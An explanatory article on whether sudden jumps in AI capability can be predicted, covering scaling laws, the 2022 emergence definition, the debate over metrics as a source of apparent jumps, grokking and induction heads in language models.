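# Can jumps in AI capability be predicted?

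## What is a capability transition, and what would predicting one mean?

A capability transition occurs when an AI system goes from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably, over a small increase in its size, its training or the time since its predecessor. The best-known cases come from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Small models of around 2020 got almost no three-digit sums right, while larger ones of the same design got a good share right. Researchers still disagree about how abrupt such changes are and whether anyone could have predicted them. This matters for safety because a developer who can't predict useful skills can't predict dangerous ones either, such as finding and exploiting flaws in other people's software.

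### How a language model learns

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine these probabilities. The parameters start out random. During training, a program feeds the model passages of human writing and checks how much probability the model gave to each actual next token. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out how to adjust every parameter slightly so that the model would have given the right token a higher probability. After trillions of tokens, the model can write fluent prose, recall facts and do some arithmetic, though nobody has written rules for these tasks. Developers find out what a new model can do by testing it after training, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, stresses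 in its explainer on emergence.

Training reduces the training loss, which is the average of the losses on all tokens. The loss on a single token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right token. This loss is 1.39 when p is one quarter, 0.69 when p is one half, and zero when p is one.

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

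Loss falls in a regular way as compute increases, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to that relation. In the simplest case it is L = a × C⁻ᵇ, where L is the loss, C is the compute, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from models they have already trained. If b were 0.05, every tenfold increase in compute would cut the loss by about 11 per cent. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that such curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude. A developer can therefore train a few small models, fit the curve, and predict the loss of a far larger model before paying to train it.

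All of this concerns pre-training, the first and most expensive stage. Developers then fine-tune the model on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They may also connect the model to tools such as a web browser, or let it write out many intermediate steps before it answers. According to Bengio and colleagues, recent improvements have come increasingly from these later stages. This complicates forecasting, because a formula for pre-training loss covers only part of how a finished system gets its abilities.

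### Why a capability differs from a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. MMLU, one of the most common, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to mathematics. The scoring rule, or metric, turns a system's answers into a number. Under "exact match", for example, an answer gets full credit if it is identical to the correct one and no credit otherwise.

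A capability is something a system can do under some achievable set-up, whether or not a test has shown it, while a score records how the system did in one set-up. Scores can overstate capability because a model may have met the test questions in its training data, or may pick the right option through a shortcut that would fail on an open-ended question. Scores can also understate capability. CSET gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks a model to work step by step. This can make a model much better at mathematics without further training, so anyone who tested the model before the technique became known would have recorded a failure. Evaluations can generally show that a capability is present, but they can rarely show that it is absent.

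The difference affects what counts as a transition. If a score jumps between two models, the underlying capability may have jumped too, or it may have grown steadily while the metric gave no partial credit. A better prompt can also make a score jump without any change to the model.

### The 2022 definition and its two claims

Most of the current debate goes back to a definition by Wei and colleagues, who call an ability emergent when it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Their evidence is a set of charts that plot task performance against training compute. On many tasks, performance stays near chance over a wide range of compute and then climbs.

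One chart covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP (13 billion parameters). Google's LaMDA models showed the same rise only at about 10²³ FLOP (68 billion parameters). This fivefold difference in compute shows that the threshold depends on more than the task. Wei and colleagues accept this and add that better training data might produce an ability at a smaller scale. *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Stanford HAI, 2022), an article for general readers by two of the same researchers, contrasts tasks on which performance surges at some threshold with tasks on which it grows predictably.

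The definition is looser than the claims people attach to it. CSET observes that its wording requires neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the rest of the paper makes clear that both are meant. Taken literally, it would cover the skills of a professional basketball player, who lacked them at age five and gained them through years of small improvements. Other writers have since defined emergence differently. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes capabilities that "appear suddenly" past a threshold, though it adds that critics dispute the suddenness. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues leaves out size and describes capabilities that are "hard to predict, even with full information about the training setup". People who argue over whether emergence is real are often arguing about different properties.

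A change in capability is sharp if performance rises steeply over a short range of scale. A change can be sharp without being unforeseeable, and vice versa.

Water changes sharply at 0 °C, where it freezes at ordinary pressure, and anyone with a thermometer can predict when this will happen because people have seen water freeze many times before. But the developer of a model larger than any before it has to reason from smaller models.

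Gradual change can surprise people just as badly. According to figures that Bengio and colleagues cite, the length of software task that AI agents complete with 80 per cent success, measured by the time a human professional would need, doubled about every seven months over the six years to 2025. At that rate, a length of one minute grows to about an hour in three and a half years, after six doublings. An observer who expects the next three and a half years to add one more hour will be far off, because steady doubling, without any jump, brings the length to 68 hours.

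How sharp a transition looks also depends on whether it is plotted against compute or time. The 2022 charts plot compute on a logarithmic axis, where a tenfold increase takes up only a short interval. The training compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, and at that pace a tenfold increase takes about seventeen months. A jump that looks abrupt on the chart can therefore be gradual in time, though it can also be sudden if a developer skips the model sizes in between.

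Another objection concerns the definition's reference to smaller models. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) imagines a world in which people had only ever built sufficiently large models. Every ability would be present from the start and nobody would have seen a small model fail, so no ability would be called emergent. The paper also objects that the definition ignores what happens inside the model. This is a fair criticism of the definition as an explanation, but it is less of a problem for forecasters, who first need a record of which models could do what. In practice, though, researchers now largely define emergence by the shape of the performance curve. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) cites a review of around 100 papers, most of which equate emergence with discontinuous appearance.

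### What a forecast may be about

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines AI predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate key indicators, such as performance or safety. This doesn't require predicting every word a system will produce. A prediction may cover a single system on a single task, or the whole field several years ahead.

Predicting the abilities of a single planned model involves four questions. Will it have a given ability at all? At what amount of compute, point in the training run or date will the ability appear? How strong will the ability be, for example right one time in five or reliable enough to use? Which abilities will the model have, including those nobody has listed?

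A forecaster may do well on one of these and badly on another. Word in Context, for example, tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one worked example, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. A forecaster who predicted in 2020 that bigger models would succeed would have been right, since Google's PaLM beat chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But GPT-3's scores stayed flat as the model grew, so they gave no basis for predicting that figure.

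The hardest question is which abilities will appear, because somebody must think of an ability before anyone can estimate its probability. Wei and colleagues gave a partial answer by pointing to BIG-Bench, a suite of more than 200 benchmarks. Even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance on dozens of its tasks, so the abilities to do those tasks were natural candidates to emerge later. But developers don't specify the tasks a language model can attempt as goals in pre-training, and Wei and colleagues concede that the full range of these tasks is probably unknown.

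Nolfi (2023), in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, separates the question of which abilities language models could acquire at all from the question of what a particular model will learn. He argues that a model trained to predict human writing needs only the abilities that humans used to write it, so its range of abilities should stay within the human range, although it may surpass people at particular skills. He contrasts this with systems that learn by trial and error, such as AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself and had no such limit. The argument is weaker now than it was in 2023, because developers routinely add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, which brings some of AlphaZero's kind of learning into language models. Even if the limit held, forecasters would still have to watch for a very wide range of human abilities.

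### Where the forecaster stands

How much anyone can foresee also depends on the evidence in hand, and there are four main positions from which to predict.

A forecaster may reason from theory before any training. For example, Wei and colleagues suggest that if a problem needs l steps of computation, each depending on the one before, a model might need on the order of l layers to solve it in a single pass. This would explain why small models fail, but it gives only a minimum number of layers, not the date when a model will succeed. A model can also get around this limit by writing out its intermediate steps, since it makes another pass through its layers for each new token. Theory can also mislead. GPT-3's developers suggested that its failure on Word in Context might come from its architecture or training objective, and proposed a different design. PaLM later succeeded without the major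 changes they had proposed, mostly because it was larger.

Researchers can predict a larger model's loss well from smaller models. Smaller models are much less useful for predicting a particular ability when they all score at chance, because their scores show no trend to extrapolate. Researchers have tried to get around this, for instance by fine-tuning the small models on the task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that a law fitted this way predicted whether an ability would emerge in models with up to four times more compute, which gives a useful but short warning.

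A developer can also predict a transition from partway through a training run. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 very small models that differed only in their random starting conditions, and tried to predict when each would learn to continue a repeated sequence. A rule based on the training loss ranked the models almost perfectly, but its median warning was only 50 training steps, by which time the change was already under way. This is detection rather than forecasting, because the signal arrives together with the event. A rule based on an internal component that forms earlier ranked the models equally well, with a median warning of 975 steps, about 15 per cent of the run. The work is a single-author preprint on toy-sized models, and Howe had to know beforehand which ability to watch for and which component forms before it.

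In the last position, a forecaster has only the public trend, drawn from published scores, release dates and estimates of compute. One such trend is the doubling of task length. Bengio and colleagues project that, if it continues, it will reach tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. Such a trend combines the effects of bigger models, better methods and more money, so gains in one may offset a shortfall in another and keep the trend going. But it is little help in predicting what the next model from a given company will do.

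Developers can use all four positions, while outsiders are mostly limited to theory and the public trend. A company has its own small models and unfinished runs, and knows what data it used and how large the next run will be. It also has internal systems that may be more capable than anything on sale. Outsiders can rarely repeat the work, since developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A change between two releases that looks like a leap to outsiders may have been a series of smaller steps to the staff, who saw the unpublished models in between. Some groups do release checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model at successive stages of training, and Howe used several such sets from small open models. Users also sometimes find prompting methods that reveal abilities the developer had missed. Anyone who claims that "nobody saw it coming" should therefore say which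 people they mean and what evidence those people had.

Anyone who claims that a transition is unpredictable should also make clear how strong the claim is. A transition is unpredictable in practice when present methods and data fail to predict it, though better ones might succeed. It is unpredictable in principle when no method could predict it from what exists beforehand, even with unlimited data and computing power. Wei and colleagues made a practical claim about one method when they wrote that simply extrapolating from smaller models would not predict emergent abilities. CSET similarly treats predicting the whole from its parts as very difficult, rather than impossible, for emergence in deep learning generally.

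## Do sudden jumps disappear when the scoring changes?

Many of the jumps in this debate come from BIG-Bench. Its creators rated each task for "breakthroughness", which is high when performance leaps at some model size instead of growing steadily. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), gives detecting figures of speech and identifying elements of the periodic table as examples of tasks that rated high. But BIG-Bench's creators noticed that the leaps disappeared under smoother metrics, which give partial credit, so doubts about the jumps date from about the time the jumps were first reported.

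Berti and colleagues cite results on three-digit addition that Ganguli and colleagues published in 2022. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

Wei and colleagues gathered many such cases for their 2022 paper. On MMLU, for instance, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did substantially better. They asked whether the scoring caused the jumps, since exact match could hide a series of small improvements. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answer improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they thought metrics were at best an incomplete explanation, because many of the jumps occurred on classification tasks, where the model only has to pick an option.

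In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned this suspicion into a theory with testable predictions. They proposed that the models improve smoothly and that the researcher's choice of metric creates the jump. The paper won an outstanding-paper award at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference.

### How steady progress can look like a jump

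The theory starts from the scaling-law assumption that the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow. The probability p of the right token then rises smoothly too, because p = e^(−loss). Exact match counts an answer of L tokens as correct only if every token is right, which happens with probability pᴸ if errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that real errors aren't independent, but the formula produces curves of the same general shape as the published jumps.

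Here is what it gives for an answer of 20 tokens:

| Probability that a token is right | Average wrong tokens per answer | Exact-match score | Expected correct answers out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6 | 0.08% | 0.04 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% | 0.6 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% | 6 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% | 18 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% | 41 |

The model makes a third fewer errors in the second row than in the first, but its score barely changes. Between the last two rows, p rises by only 0.04 and the score more than doubles.

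A small test makes the early part of the curve look even flatter. With 50 questions, a model at p = 0.80 will score zero more than half the time. At p = 0.70 a zero is almost certain, and a developer would need about 1,250 questions to expect a single correct answer. So the chart shows models failing the task completely and then succeeding, although they were improving all along. With only a few large models, the steep part of the curve can also fall between data points and look like a single leap.

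Longer answers also delay the visible rise. According to *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026), if the error rate on each part of an answer falls as N^(−α), where N is the size of the model, the rise for a k-part answer becomes visible only in a model about k^(1/α) times larger than the one needed for a one-part answer. With α = 0.5, a 20-part answer would need a model about 400 times larger.

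The same reasoning makes the jump in the addition results look much less sudden. If an answer consisted of three independent digits, scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent would correspond to about 22, 43 and 93 per cent of digits right. The first gain came with a doubling in model size and the second with a thirteenfold increase, so accuracy per digit rose no faster for each doubling after 13 billion parameters than before. These per-digit figures are calculated from the formula, though, and nobody measured the digits separately.

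Multiple-choice tests create jumps in a different way, because each answer is marked either right or wrong. A model that gives the right option a probability of 30 per cent and a wrong one 31 per cent gets no credit. If a slightly larger model reverses the two figures, it gets full credit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the general case, in which a continuous score improves with scale but the benchmark reports only the probability that the score exceeds a threshold. If many questions cross their thresholds at about the same model size, the average score jumps.

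### Three tests of the theory

Schaeffer and colleagues tested four models from the GPT-3 family, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Under exact match, scores for answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump. When they re-scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to reach the right answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also generated more test questions to measure accuracy more finely, and found that even the smallest model scored above chance under exact match. Scores fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as expected from pᴸ.

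The outputs were identical under both metrics, so a change in the models can't explain why only one curve jumps. But Berti and colleagues raise several objections, including that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 is only one edit away but wrong by 7,000. This is true, but people also add long numbers digit by digit, so correct digits are a reasonable sign of partial skill.

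Berti and colleagues' objection to the charts is stronger. Schaeffer and colleagues plot the finer exact-match results on a logarithmic axis, where a rise from 10 to 100 per cent takes up the same space as a rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent. For longer answers, accuracy still climbs from below 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent by the largest model. This climb is consistent with the theory, but it means the jump in exact match hasn't gone away. Berti and colleagues also point out that the claimed agreement between theory and data is only qualitative, with no statistical test. The experiment included no model between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap, so it can't show how smooth the curve is in the range where most of the improvement happened.

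For the second test, Schaeffer and colleagues surveyed published BIG-Bench results. If jumps belong to particular models and tasks, they should appear under any reasonable metric. To find jumps, they divided the difference between a model family's best and worst scores by the typical change in score between one model size and the next. At most five of the 39 metrics showed possible jumps. The researchers also checked a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had labelled by hand, in which only four metrics showed jumps. Multiple-choice accuracy and exact match accounted for more than 92 per cent of the listed cases.

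Berti and colleagues think the cut-off for the calculated score, 100, is too strict. Results of 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent from four models would give a calculated score of only 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump. But the hand-labelled list, which doesn't depend on that cut-off, gave a similar result. A more serious limitation is that the 92 per cent figure would mean little if most tasks used only those two metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues note that BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, which reduces this concern, but the figure doesn't show how many of the tasks that jumped under those two metrics improved smoothly under another.

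Schaeffer and colleagues could check this directly only for the LaMDA models, whose outputs were public. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy had jumped, the jumps disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities a model gives to the options. Berti and colleagues count three such tasks, since a fourth task in the chart had shown no jump to begin with.

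In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues produced jumps on purpose. They chose image models because they knew of no reports of abrupt new abilities in them. They trained small networks called autoencoders to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error fell below a chosen cut-off, an "ability" to rebuild images suddenly appeared. In another experiment, networks that classified handwritten characters improved steadily, but the improvement looked sudden when the researchers gave credit only if every character in a set was right.

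These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump by itself, but we can't tell from them how many of the published jumps arose this way. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". He and his coauthors were more careful in the paper, where they wrote that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages and that nothing in the paper rules out real ones.

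### Thresholds that remain under smoother metrics

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) directly challenged the idea that sudden jumps disappear when the scoring changes, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 language models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, tested them on 12 sets of tasks, and plotted performance against training loss instead of model size. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, regardless of their size or the amount of text they were trained on.

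On eight of the task sets, performance improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Those four were MMLU, a Chinese examination benchmark called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems. The threshold remained when Du and colleagues replaced accuracy on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the Brier score and the probability of the right option.

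Du and colleagues also explain why a continuous metric can improve without any gain in ability. On questions with four options, a model that always gives option A a probability of 100 per cent has an average Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better). A model that gives every option 25 per cent scores 0.75, half as much, though neither model can tell right answers from wrong ones. Du and colleagues therefore count only scores below 0.75 as progress. They argue that the LaMDA results have the same problem, since by their reading only the largest model did better than giving every option equal probability. That reading depends on an assumption about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the scores.

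Loss on the right answer can mislead in a similar way. Xia and colleagues found that it fell smoothly on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. Du and colleagues reply that loss on the wrong options fell too, and that the two diverged only near the end of training. A model that assigns higher probability to all the options has learned something about language, but it still can't pick the right one. This weakens the evidence from loss much more for multiple-choice tasks than for arithmetic, where the model writes its own answer.

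Du and colleagues found that performance begins to improve once a model's loss falls below about 2.2, and that the improvement is then gradual. Models with a higher loss show no trend to extend, so the results are better evidence that improvement is unpredictable than that it is sudden. They tested continuous metrics on only two of the four task sets, both multiple-choice, so exact-match scoring could still explain the mathematics results. The 2.2 threshold applies only to their training text and their way of splitting it into tokens.

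Other cases depend on metrics that give partial credit but aren't smooth. Berti and colleagues point to jumps in French–English translation, including one that Jacob Steinhardt reported in 2022 under BLEU, which counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference text. But Schaeffer and colleagues show that BLEU is a sharp metric. It usually looks at sequences of up to four words and multiplies the results, so a perfect three-word translation can score zero because it has no four-word sequence. A jump under BLEU is therefore weak evidence that an ability appeared suddenly.

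Gu and colleagues (2025), as described by Berti and colleagues, provide a better counterexample. They mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text and measured how much models learned about the people in them. Below a certain model size, or a certain share of biographies in the mixture, the models memorised almost none of the facts. Past that point learning rose sharply, and the change also showed in the loss on held-out text, a continuous metric. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports breaks in several continuous measures at once. Abrupt changes within single training runs provide separate evidence.

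Both camps usually compare one model per size, so they miss how much results vary by chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many copies of each model that differed only in their random seed. Berti and colleagues report 200 to 250 small models per size for the counting and addition tasks. For a test with real language, Zhao's team reset the last layers of two existing models, with about 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and retrained each with 80 seeds.

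Near the size where a breakthrough occurs, copies of a model trained with different random seeds fell into two groups, one that mostly failed and one that mostly succeeded. Scoring the copies with continuous loss metrics did not remove this split. As size increased, the share of successful copies rose smoothly. A chart with one copy per size can therefore show a jump or a steady rise, depending on the seeds. A developer who can afford only one large run could get a model from either group, even though the odds of success rise smoothly with size.

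Sun and Wang (2025) looked for jumps across far more models. According to Berti and colleagues, the study covered 1,186 openly available models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and none of the twelve benchmarks showed the sharp rise from chance that the 2022 definition describes. This is good evidence that jumps aren't a general rule, but weaker evidence about any single family of models. Families can cross a threshold at different sizes, as GPT-3 and LaMDA did on arithmetic, and pooling them spreads the change over a wide range of sizes.

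As of late 2026, few researchers argue that scoring explains all of the reported jumps or none of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the jumps but not all, and that nobody yet knows which changes in behaviour reflect new mechanisms inside the model. Some critics think performance curves can't show this. Krakauer and colleagues (2025) argue that a claim of emergence needs evidence of a simpler internal mechanism that explains the new behaviour, and Berti and colleagues say that nobody has tested most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list for such a mechanism.

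### Why a smooth curve is not yet a forecast

*Emergent abilities and grokking*, a post by the computer scientist Boaz Barak on the blog Windows on Theory, compares the problem to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. With training, the athlete's jumps get steadily higher, while the probability of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Measuring height shows the athlete was improving all along, but in a race only clearing the hurdle counts.

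Many real tasks can fail because of a single error. One wrong step can ruin a long chain of reasoning, a program with one faulty line may not run, and some cyberattacks need every stage to work. For such tasks, exact match is closer to what the people affected care about than the share of correct tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and they knew of no study of whether people's own judgements have thresholds.

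An ability scored with a sharp metric can still be predicted. If a forecaster knows how p will grow and how many tokens (L) must be right, the formula gives the exact-match score. But the formula also magnifies errors in the forecast of p. Suppose the next model will have p = 0.92 and the forecaster predicts 0.90. On a 20-token answer, the forecast is 12 per cent and the true score will be 19 per cent. For small errors, the percentage error in the score is about L times the percentage error in p, so scores on long answers are much harder to predict. On a 100-token answer, the same mistake makes the true score about nine times the forecast. If the model's wrong tokens cluster within an answer, that would add to the problem, because the formula assumes they don't.

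It's also much easier to find a smooth metric after the results are in. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that some jumps on BIG-Bench would appear by chance, because it has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families. That makes close to 90,000 combinations (the paper says about a million). With so many choices, a researcher can also search for a metric without a jump. Such a metric can still show that a model was improving while its main score stayed flat. But to predict the next model's score, a forecaster must choose the metric beforehand and know how to convert it into the score that matters. In Wei and colleagues' six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss improved early, but they couldn't use it to predict the scale at which the scores would rise.

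*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking any claimed jump by using a continuous score, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts and removing worked examples from them. It also recommends looking for internal measures that change before the visible jump. These checks are good at identifying claimed jumps that aren't real, and the last could give some warning of an ability that someone has already chosen to track.

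It is easy to see what to measure in arithmetic, because the digits are natural parts of the answer. But if no model has done a task yet, such as a new kind of scientific work, we may not know what its parts are or how many must go right. Barak concludes that even if we can precisely predict a model's loss, we may not be able to tell which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute can't.

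## Do networks change abruptly during training?

The best evidence that some jumps are real comes from experiments that follow a single network through training. Researchers test checkpoints saved every so many steps (a step is one round of adjustments to the parameters) and look at what has changed inside the network. They often call the abrupt changes they find phase transitions, a term physicists use more strictly.

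### What physics requires of a phase transition

A phase transition is a change in the collective state of many interacting parts. Physicists describe this state with a number called an order parameter, which depends on a control parameter. For a piece of iron, the order parameter is the magnetisation, which measures how far the magnetic atoms line up with each other, and the control parameter is temperature. Heated iron loses its magnetisation at a critical point of about 770 °C.

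In a first-order transition, such as water boiling, the order parameter jumps. In a second-order transition, such as iron becoming magnetic, it rises continuously from zero as the metal cools past the critical point. So a phase transition in physics needn't involve a jump. Both kinds become sharper as the system grows. In a cluster of a few dozen atoms, the magnetisation fades over a range of temperatures. Adding atoms narrows this range, and the change is perfectly sharp only in the limit of infinite size.

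Most machine-learning studies have something that could serve as an order parameter, such as accuracy on unseen questions, and a point at which it starts to change. Few check whether the change gets sharper as models get larger. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, for example, follows one model with 3.6 million parameters as it learns to write like Shakespeare, one character at a time. Early in training, random fragments give way to real words, and several measures of the model's vocabulary shift together. The study treats this coherence as the order parameter. But it tests only one model size, so it can't show whether the change gets sharper in larger models, and the ordinary loss curves show no break when the shift happens. A word also counts as correct only if every letter is right, so part of the shift could come from the scoring.

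In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell object to the comparison with physics. Temperature is a single quantity, whereas the "scale" of a language model refers to billions of interdependent parameters, a vast body of human writing, or both. It is also unclear whether abilities have distinct phases. And a computer program may do nothing useful until its last piece is in place, then improve suddenly without anything emergent having happened. They therefore ask for evidence of a simpler internal mechanism.

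This is a reasonable standard for calling something emergent, and some of the experiments below come close to meeting it. The label matters less for forecasting, because a jump in performance is just as hard to predict from a model's earlier scores if it happened because the model gained the last component it needed.

### Grokking: success long after memorisation

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported the best-known abrupt change. They trained small networks of about 400,000 parameters on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 97, for example, 96 + 2 gives 1. For division modulo 97, they trained a network on half of all possible problems and tested it on the rest. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

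The network got almost all of its training problems right within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of success on the unseen problems until about 100,000 steps, and it needed close to a million to get almost all of them right. Power and colleagues called this late success grokking. The change looks very steep on their chart, which has a logarithmic axis, but it may have lasted hundreds of thousands of steps.

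Grokking depends heavily on the set-up. It is most pronounced when the network has barely enough data to work out the rule. With more data, the network tends to succeed on training problems and unseen problems at about the same time. On one task, when the network was trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the problems, removing one percentage point of data lengthened the median wait for success on unseen problems by 40 to 50 per cent. With weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the parameters, the network needed less than half as much data as with most other adjustments. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression, a basic statistical method, so a long plateau followed by sudden success doesn't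 require a large network, or a neural network at all.

Grokking also has one of the more rigorous links to physics. The survey *Evidence of Phase Transitions* describes Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel's analysis of a two-layer network in which a memorising solution competes with a general one. As training conditions change, the general solution becomes the more stable of the two and the order parameter jumps, as in a first-order transition. The survey also cites a caution from Bahri and colleagues that "phase transition" is mostly a metaphor in deep learning, because training happens far from thermal equilibrium.

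### Steady progress behind a flat score

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens during the plateau. They trained a one-layer network to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon fitted those pairs, but took about 10,000 passes through the data to reach nearly 100 per cent accuracy on the others.

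They then analyzed the trained network and found that it adds by rotation. It turns each input into an angle on a circle and combines the two angles. Each candidate answer c then gets a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), where a and b are the inputs, w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. The right answer gets the maximum score of 1. A single value of k wouldn't be reliable, because a wrong answer can score almost as high. For example, a candidate that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at k = 14, but −0.99 at k = 35. The network combines the scores for five values of k, so that only the right answer scores high for all of them.

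Once they knew the mechanism, Nanda and colleagues could measure it separately from the rest of the network. The "restricted loss" is the network's error with only the five rotations kept, and the "excluded loss" is its error with only the rotations removed. Both changed steadily before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. The network first memorised its training pairs, then gradually built the rotation mechanism, and finally weight decay removed the memorised answers. Accuracy jumped in this last stage, when the mechanism was already in place.

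This is strong evidence that a gradual process can produce a sudden change in score. But Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to know which rotations to look for. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Using them to forecast a new ability is harder.

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) had already reported hidden progress on a task with almost no partial credit. A network receives a string of, say, 50 random bits and has to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits is odd or even. It isn't given the positions of those three bits, and there are 19,600 possible combinations. A rule that uses two of the right bits and one wrong bit does no better than chance. In most of the networks, the error therefore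 stayed near 50 per cent for a long time and then fell quickly.

In Barak and colleagues' mathematical analysis, each update slightly strengthens the influence of the relevant bits, long before this affects the error. This gradual progress explains why training doesn't behave like a random search for the right combination. A random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but none of a million runs did. When the researchers restarted training from the same initial parameters with different examples, the network took about the same time to succeed, so the starting point largely set the timing.

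They also proved that, in a simplified network, the share of training time spent with an error of at least 49 per cent approaches 100 per cent as the problem grows. This resembles the sharpening that physics requires, except that it depends on the size of the problem, whereas a physicist would want to vary the size of the network. In two of their network designs, the error fell steadily from the start, without a plateau. Whether a network learns a given task abruptly or gradually can therefore depend on its architecture.

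### Induction heads: an abrupt change in language models

Language models also go through at least one abrupt change in how they use the text they are given. Nearly all are transformers, networks that contain many attention heads. For each token, an attention head determines which earlier tokens to draw information from. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, studied 34 transformers and traced the change to a type of attention head that continues repeated sequences.

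Suppose a story mentions the Dursleys, and the model splits the name into "Durs" and "leys". When "Durs" appears again, the model should predict "leys". This takes two attention heads in different layers. The first stores, at each token, a record of the token before it, so the record at "leys" is "Durs". The second, called the induction head, needs that record to locate "leys" when "Durs" reappears, and then raises the probability of "leys" as the next token.

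Olsson and colleagues measured how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. A large difference means that the model uses the earlier text well to predict what comes next, which is called in-context learning. The difference was below 0.15 until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it had reached roughly 0.4, and it stayed there. This means that the probability the model gave the correct token went from less than 1.2 times as high at the later position as at the earlier one to about 1.5 times as high. Induction heads formed in the same period, which for large models came only 1 or 2 per cent of the way through training. Some predictions got worse, and the models predicted the first "Mrs Potter" less well after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley".

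Timing alone doesn't prove that induction heads caused the improvement, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened on the models. One-layer models, which can't link two heads in sequence, never showed the change. When the researchers altered the design so that a single head could also use the preceding token, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier than before. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning.

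The evidence for large models is weaker. Olsson and colleagues had only 15 snapshots of each large model's training and didn't remove heads from their full-scale models. Some other change at the same time, such as a general ability to combine layers, could have produced both the heads and the improvement.

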